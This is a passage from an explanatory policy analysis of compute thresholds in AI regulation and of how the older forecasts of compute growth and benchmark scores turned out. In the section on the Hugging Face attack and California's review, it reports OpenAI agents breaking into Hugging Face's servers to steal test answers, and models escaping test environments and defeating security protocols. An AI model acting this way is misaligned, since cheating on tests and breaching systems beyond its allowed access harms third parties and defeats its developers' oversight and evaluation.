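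People have also moved between the companies and the states. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' guide to implementing California's law, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen, another of the guide's writers, has joined the state office that receives incident reports under the law, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has gone to OpenAI. These moves show that the two groups are in contact, but not who persuaded whom.

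### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators usually want a rule to apply before a dangerous model is in use. Developers have to budget for compute before training starts, so they know in advance whether a run will cross a threshold. The EU therefore requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

Before a model is trained, a rule based on abilities is harder to apply than one based on compute. The first draft of California's SB 1047, in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models expected to perform about as well. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying before training that a model wouldn't have hazardous abilities. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected that this made developers predict a model's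 performance before the model existed, under threat of perjury. This was a good objection because scaling laws forecast loss much better than they forecast particular abilities.

Sastry and colleagues added that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a large model takes a building with thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. A government can stop someone from buying chips more easily than it can stop an idea from spreading. Officials can also count chips and operations, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

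Biden's order took advantage of the hardware being visible. Besides its threshold for models, it required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its full rated speed, would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days.

Training a model at the threshold would take five weeks at a third of the rated speed, as OpenAI usually assumes. The government would therefore have known which facilities could quickly train a model above the threshold, even if a developer hadn't reported one.

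Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so most small developers fall below a threshold and need no separate exemption. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. At a third of that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 8.3 million chip-hours, which cost about $17 million at $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. Hardly any university could pay for that, though a well-funded start-up could afford the run of 10^25 FLOP.

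Compute is easy to count only with access to a lab's records, though. Most leading labs keep their totals secret, so outsiders usually can't tell which models a law covers, and regulators depend on developers to report those models.

### What each rule counts and requires

| Rule | Threshold | What counts toward the total | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Operations used in training, with no further detail | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
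| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All work before release that improves the model, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for enforcement powers |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Training, with a separate test for fine-tuned versions | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
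| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish safety practices and model reports, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test | Close to California's definition since an amendment | Publish safety practices, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
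| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Modeled largely on California's definition | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 |

*AI and Compute* counted the training of a single model. A developer could avoid a law written that narrowly by stopping pretraining just below the threshold and using far more compute for reinforcement learning afterward. California prevented this by adding later training to the total (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which matters for distillation.

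The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Its developer can present evidence that it isn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. In California, the 10^26 threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so state officials can't apply the law to a smaller model even if it does well on a test of dangerous capabilities.

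The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have left more room for adjustment by having a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027. According to a July 2025 review by the Carnegie Endowment, critics worried that the state still couldn't replace compute with better metrics as the technology changed. The law might then have covered routine work while missing small models with dangerous abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

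Yet the law Newsom signed a year later kept the same compute threshold. Legislators responded to opposition to SB 53 mainly by reducing what it required and whom it covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) do acknowledge the problem Newsom had raised, stating that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

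New York followed California's approach. The RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition of an agreed amendment, which brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois then required the audits that California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them.

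The federal definition no longer includes compute. The June 2026 executive order sets no compute figure, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. It relies instead on a classified assessment of models' cybersecurity capabilities.

### Is compute a good enough filter?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She had also co-authored *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that offered 10^26 as an example. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to cover the wrong models.

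Much of her evidence consists of small models that outperform big ones. One example is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and did worse on common tests than Meta's later Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Measured by parameters, the better model was about 22 times smaller. But Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the gap in compute is much narrower:

Falcon: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

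Llama 3: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model still used only about a fifth as much compute as the other. This supports Hooker's argument, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest, and it shows why laws should count operations instead of parameters.

Hooker also pointed out that extra compute at inference can improve a model's answers without adding to the total the law counts. This criticism has become more important since 2024, as labs have released models that reason at length before answering.

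She recommended an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, and thresholds that move with the field, such as one covering the models that used the most compute in a given year. A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But it would track danger poorly, because a model that could help someone make a weapon does not become safer when other developers train larger ones.

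In *Training Compute Thresholds*, published the same year, Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators could then test those models and base any stricter requirements on the results. Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that a law shouldn't use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. But they thought it was a better first filter than the alternatives because developers can estimate it before training and others can check it, at little cost.

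The accuracy the filter needs therefore depends on the legal consequences of exceeding the threshold. If the developer only has to publish a report, including a harmless model by mistake creates little burden. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. A crude threshold is easier to justify in a transparency law than in one that can block a release.

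A compute threshold used as a first filter misses dangerous models below it, because they don't trigger closer scrutiny. Another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek's latest models were outside California's law, although government testers had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for the company's models of that period, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, which is lower than California's.

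California's only built-in process for updating its definitions is slow. From 2027, the state's technology department must report each year on whether they need updating, and the legislature must then act to change them. Meanwhile, the threshold is likely to cover more models. Carnegie's analysts reported that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 in October 2025. Crowell & Moring cite a forecast of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

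Researchers at OpenAI measured two trends that now give legislators opposing reasons to change the threshold. One reason to raise it is that companies are spending more on training, so a fixed number covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. But better algorithms also let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. Before choosing a number, legislators have to decide whether the law should cover the largest developers or the most dangerous models.

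### Anthropic's proposal and the objection from Sacks

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would have to meet a financial test as well:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

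Developers that met both conditions would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, update their risk reports every six months and hire independent evaluators. The framework sets out ways for a government agency to block or deter dangerous releases. According to the framework, the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on abilities might make sense.

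The proposal became the subject of a political dispute in October, when a draft bill leaked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and had been shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement and argues that the company had missed the bill's central flaw.

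David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that large labs could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

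Sacks would be right about a law that used 10^25 FLOP as its only threshold, since a start-up can buy that much compute for less than $20 million. Anthropic's financial tests are meant to exempt such companies. Under the June framework, a company with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt no matter how large its models were. Falling chip prices wouldn't change that, and the framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation.

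His word "eventually" fits fast-growing companies better. A start-up might adapt a large open model into a product and reach $500 million in sales. Whether it "develops" a model that took 10^25 FLOP then depends on whose compute counts, the question Brundage and colleagues raised in 2020. The framework's definition of a covered developer doesn't answer it. A bill could answer it by counting only the compute a company uses itself, or by setting a separate threshold for adapted models, as SB 1047 did.

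The financial tests have their own drawback, because they exempt a small lab even if its model is dangerous. That may be acceptable while dangerous models are expensive to build, but the problem grows as better algorithms make such models cheaper.

### Anthropic reveals how little compute it uses

Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and later co-founded Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he included models that had advanced what AI could do. He said people outside the company generally overestimated its training compute, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

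The disclosure weakens Sacks's case for treating 10^25 FLOP as far behind the frontier. If some leading models take less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold near 10^27 would miss them. It also weakens the case for compute thresholds in general, including the one Anthropic proposed, because a company with unusually good algorithms can have very capable models with a modest compute total. McCandlish accepted this and said rules should also consider models' abilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

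His statement gives no figure for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. According to backslashN, the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic didn't make the total look smaller by leaving out reinforcement learning.

If at least one Claude model is above the 10^26 threshold, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law and has to publish a safety framework. But the law also requires a separate report on each new frontier model, and a Claude model below the threshold wouldn't need one. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The gap would matter more if the company changed its policy, or if another efficient developer never crossed the threshold.

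McCandlish said that Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expected a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to burden its rivals, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic also says it can't see its rivals' training data, and a rich company can bear the cost of a rule that applies to everyone.

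The disclosure is a bigger problem for international agreements. backslashN pointed out that many proposals for slowing AI development depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a developer can train a leading model with less than 10^26 FLOP, inspectors have to watch many more facilities. Chips that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in five weeks could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in three and a half days, or a cluster a tenth of the size could finish the smaller run in five weeks.

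### The Hugging Face attack and California's review

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had kept an incident earlier in 2026 outside the rules. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

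The state's explanation was less specific. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He could have meant the compute threshold, but the law also sets a threshold for harm. The critical safety incidents it covers include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft of test answers that hurt nobody might not qualify, no matter how much compute went into the models.

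So lowering the compute threshold might not have made the attack reportable. Anthropic's June framework proposes a similar list of incidents and also requires death or injury for loss of control to count, so the attack might not have been reportable under that framework either. A duty to report any serious break-in by an AI system would cover this kind of case more directly. As it was, the public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

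California has begun to move in that direction. In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order cited AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols, and it led to a review of the state's AI safety laws. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of both *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was one of the experts who advised on the review.

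California released its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

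The main recommendations include baseline state standards for all AI companies but no new compute figure. These standards would cover efficient developers and small models that the current threshold misses, but they would also expose start-ups much more directly than Anthropic's proposal does to the costs Sacks warned about. The size of those costs would depend on what the standards required. The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will have to decide which to adopt.

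## How the trends compare with what happened after 2022

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest models would have crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations in the middle of 2020. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025. Enough time has passed to check most of the old trends and forecasts in this way.

### Extending OpenAI's trend line

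AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, in October 2017. December 2026 is 110 months later, which makes 32.35 doublings of 3.4 months each:

1.5 × 10^23 × 2^32.35 ≈ 8 × 10^32 FLOP.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the extended trend is more than a million times too high. Labs may have done larger runs in secret. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post about McCandlish's disclosure, guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took around 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the training run Anthropic has postponed to January will take about 1.5 × 10^27. The trend would still be half a million times too high for the postponed run.

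Nobody could carry out a run of 8 × 10^32 FLOP. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At a third of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in 12 days, but a run of 8 × 10^32 FLOP would take it about 50,000 years.

As Lyzhov argued, training compute fell behind OpenAI's trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. GPT-3, in May 2020, used at most twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although the trend implied more than 500 times as much. Growth then resumed, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The average doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4 is longer, about eight months, because it includes the flat years before GPT-3.

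The 2022 recount by Sevilla and colleagues had the opposite problem, because its trend for the largest systems turned out to be too low. They found that the compute of these systems was doubling every 9.9 months and had reached about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Extending that trend to July 2025 gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1/35 of what Grok 4 used. Their estimate for ordinary notable systems, a doubling every 5.7 months, has been much more accurate. Epoch AI now puts growth since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months. The two estimates share twelve years of data, though, so their agreement is only partly a new test of the trend.

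Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last "several more years" if companies had enough economic incentive, but they never predicted anything like 10^32 FLOP. In the November 2019 addendum, OpenAI's researchers said they were very uncertain but still saw "many reasons that the trend could continue," although by then no published system was close to the trend line.

Greg Brockman made the firmest prediction. Carey quotes him telling Congress that the trend would continue "for the next 5 years," which would have meant a training run of about 10^29 FLOP by June 2023. GPT-4, released that March, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5,000 times less.

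### When would the money run out?

In July 2018, Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to keep up with the trend. The compute in the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The exact figures are slightly lower, which would bring his deadlines forward by a few months.)

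He started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. He set the spending limit for companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. For the US government he set it at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, a share comparable to the Manhattan Project's. Companies could therefore keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for five or six. New chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years.

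Carey called these upper limits and said that growth might stop sooner. It did, but not because of money, since training GPT-3 cost only several million dollars. In 2024, after his deadlines for companies had passed, the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, said "not quite yet" on whether anyone had spent over $1 billion training one model. The most expensive run therefore cost less than a twentieth of what Carey thought a company could afford.

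Carey also worked out when the trend would pass certain milestones, including the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. The median of the estimates he used was 10^18 operations a second, which gives a total of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The 2018 trend would have reached that total by early 2022, whereas Grok 4 came close to it in 2025.

This comparison has little value as a measure of ability. The estimates Carey used ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, and AlphaGo Zero had already passed the milestone under the lowest estimate. He also assumed that the AI would learn as efficiently as a person, with similar built-in knowledge and similar data.

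### CSET's three limits

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, extended the trend again in January 2022. In a paper with the same title as OpenAI's, *AI and Compute*, they considered how much longer computing power could drive progress and argued that its growth would run into limits on cost, chips and engineering.

For cost, they used Google's cloud prices, at which one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. They then compared the largest model on the trend line with other very expensive projects:

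| Date | The largest model on the trend would cost more than |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) |
| June 2026 | The entire US economy's output for a year |

Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

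The supply of chips would have run out even earlier. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centers. By the end of 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every chip in every cloud data center for three years. If the true number of chips were ten times their estimate, the trend would have reached that point only a year later.

The engineering limit was communication between chips, which OpenAI had also noted in 2018. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model, had to be split across 280 chips, and its developers trained several copies at once on 4,480 chips in total. Some experts doubted that anyone could spread this kind of training across many more chips.

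Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might have broken already. By their own figures, it had already broken when GPT-3 came out. Their trend line, which was lower than one drawn from AlphaGo Zero, implied 20,000 petaflop/s-days for the largest model at that point, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. Yet their introduction described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. Extending even their lower line to December 2026 gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, about 35,000 times more than Grok 4 used.

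They were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and less on scale, and advised governments to focus on talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. They also thought OpenAI had been slow to produce GPT-4 because it had turned to adapting GPT-3 for particular products. GPT-4 came out 14 months later. According to leaked details, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 chips, more than five times as many as Megatron-Turing used.

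Lohn and Musser estimated the resources needed for GPT-4 surprisingly well. Using the 2020 scaling laws, they calculated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 chips running for a year. Outside estimates for the real GPT-4 are about 240,000 petaflop/s-days and the equivalent of 6,500 chips running for a year. But they underestimated how soon a company would build such a model and how much further others would go.

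The engineering limit turned out to be the least serious. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data center could do over 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

### How spending grew instead

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year, slightly faster than in Lohn and Musser's most optimistic case. Together these roughly account for the growth in training compute:

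3.5 (spending) × 1.49 (compute per dollar) ≈ 5.2 times a year.

Companies' total investment in AI equipment and buildings has also grown greatly. Epoch AI puts it at nearly $1 trillion a year, about the figure Amodei and Hernandez gave in 2018 for the entire world's hardware budget.

Carey's argument also applies to the slower trend, because training costs can't keep growing much faster than the economy. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to his $20 billion limit for companies in about two and a half years, and to his $200 billion limit for government in just over four.

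Other constraints may come sooner. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, only half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs. Leading labs have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't do so indefinitely. Labs have also been training for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile, and expects leading labs to reach that limit around 2027, though it could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. Labs could compensate by using more chips, and overall Epoch thinks the growth trends in compute, power and spending can continue through 2030.

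It isn't certain when a training run will reach the next power of ten, 10^27 FLOP. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on whether anyone would do so before June 2027. If OpenAI's old trend had continued, someone would have done so in 2021.

### Forecasts of test scores

People who extended the compute trend expected too much growth, while forecasts of test scores were generally too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. These forecasts had dates and numbers, so they are much easier to score than the predictions about AI policy that Whittlestone and Clark made the same month.

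About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. They gave a range of probabilities for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of school and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
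| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52 percent in 2025. Steinhardt, whose research group had created the benchmark, thought even that was surprisingly fast, but AI reached that score three years earlier than forecast.

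The forecasters had some excuses. The prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark, and the website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety had no such limit on its ranges and still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 percent by then.

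The timing also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. The 50.3 percent came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7 percent, and the forecasts would have seemed too optimistic. Even someone who is right about the general direction will find it hard to forecast the score on a particular date when it can rise 43 points in a day.

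Minerva was Google's language model PaLM with further training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning step by step, and Google had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. No one could have learned about these methods from the growth rate of training compute, even if they knew it exactly.

Forecasts improved after that. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following June, and both results were well within his ranges. The forecasting site Metaculus did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters missed the MMLU result again, predicting about 72.5 percent when GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. In another tournament, generalist forecasters with excellent records at first gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. They apparently didn't know about the Minerva result. The best score reached 69.6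 percent by June 2023.

AI did worse than forecast only on the test that used altered pictures. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming capable faster than it was becoming reliable. An official who followed only the mathematics and knowledge scores would have missed this gap.

Most benchmarks now stop being useful within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues found. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI systems went from scoring about 20 percent on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. In 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but failed to solve its hardest problem, and in 2026 several got a perfect score. Forecasting scores on these tests has also become less useful, because three years later a test often no longer distinguishes the best systems.

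### Compute that a training count misses

Training compute also became a less complete measure of what labs were spending to improve their models. One gap is inference. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, a third of the six needed in training. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters gives a short answer of 500 tokens:

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10^14 FLOP.

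A language model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token takes 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it reasons through a hard problem for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times as much. The model may do far better on the problem, but its training compute is the same in both cases. A billion of the longer answers would take 10^25 FLOP, about half as much as training GPT-4.

Some estimates of training compute include reinforcement learning and others don't. Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into reinforcement learning, and OpenAI counted it. McCandlish's figure for the Claude models also includes it. But an outsider who multiplies a language model's parameters by the number of tokens it was pretrained on will miss it. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect it either, as Kaplan noted.

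These omissions became important in 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its Capabilities Index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Growth in training compute did not change comparably, so anyone tracking only compute would have missed the acceleration. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer had been, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

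It is hard to say how much each change contributed to the acceleration, because labs started using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within a few months of one another. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models got only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of work labs were training for.

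The largest training run also stopped being a reliable guide to the best model. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI's algorithms lagged behind its rivals'. The labs also spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods, which a count of training compute leaves out.

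This supports part of Lohn and Musser's forecast. Algorithms and cheaper ways of adapting models became more important, as they expected, but companies also kept increasing their spending on compute. *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later CSET brief, judged that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. That fits the move to smaller models such as GPT-5 better than it fits the growth in data centers.

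### The old measures and the results

| Measure or forecast | What extending it implied | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of well-known results, doubling every 3.4 months (2018) | 8 × 10^32 FLOP by December 2026 | Largest known run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Too high by more than a millionfold |
| Compute of notable systems, doubling every 5.7 months (2022) | 4.3-fold growth a year | 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010 | Held, though the data overlap |
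| Compute of the largest systems, doubling every 9.9 months (2022) | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025 | Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Too low by a factor of 35 |
| Algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, doubling every 16 months (2020) | 1.7-fold gain a year | Most estimates for language models are about threefold or higher | Right direction, probably too slow for language models |
| Scaling law for loss (2020) | Loss keeps falling smoothly as compute grows | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly, but the 2020 advice on model size was wrong | Good for forecasting loss, poor for dividing a budget |
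| Unpredictable abilities (2022) | Scores on particular tasks stay hard to forecast | Partial credit removes some jumps, but many tasks still follow no reliable trend | Mostly held |
| Forecasts of MATH scores (2021) | 12.7% in 2022 and 52% in 2025 | 50.3% in 2022 and 69.6% in 2023 | Much too low |
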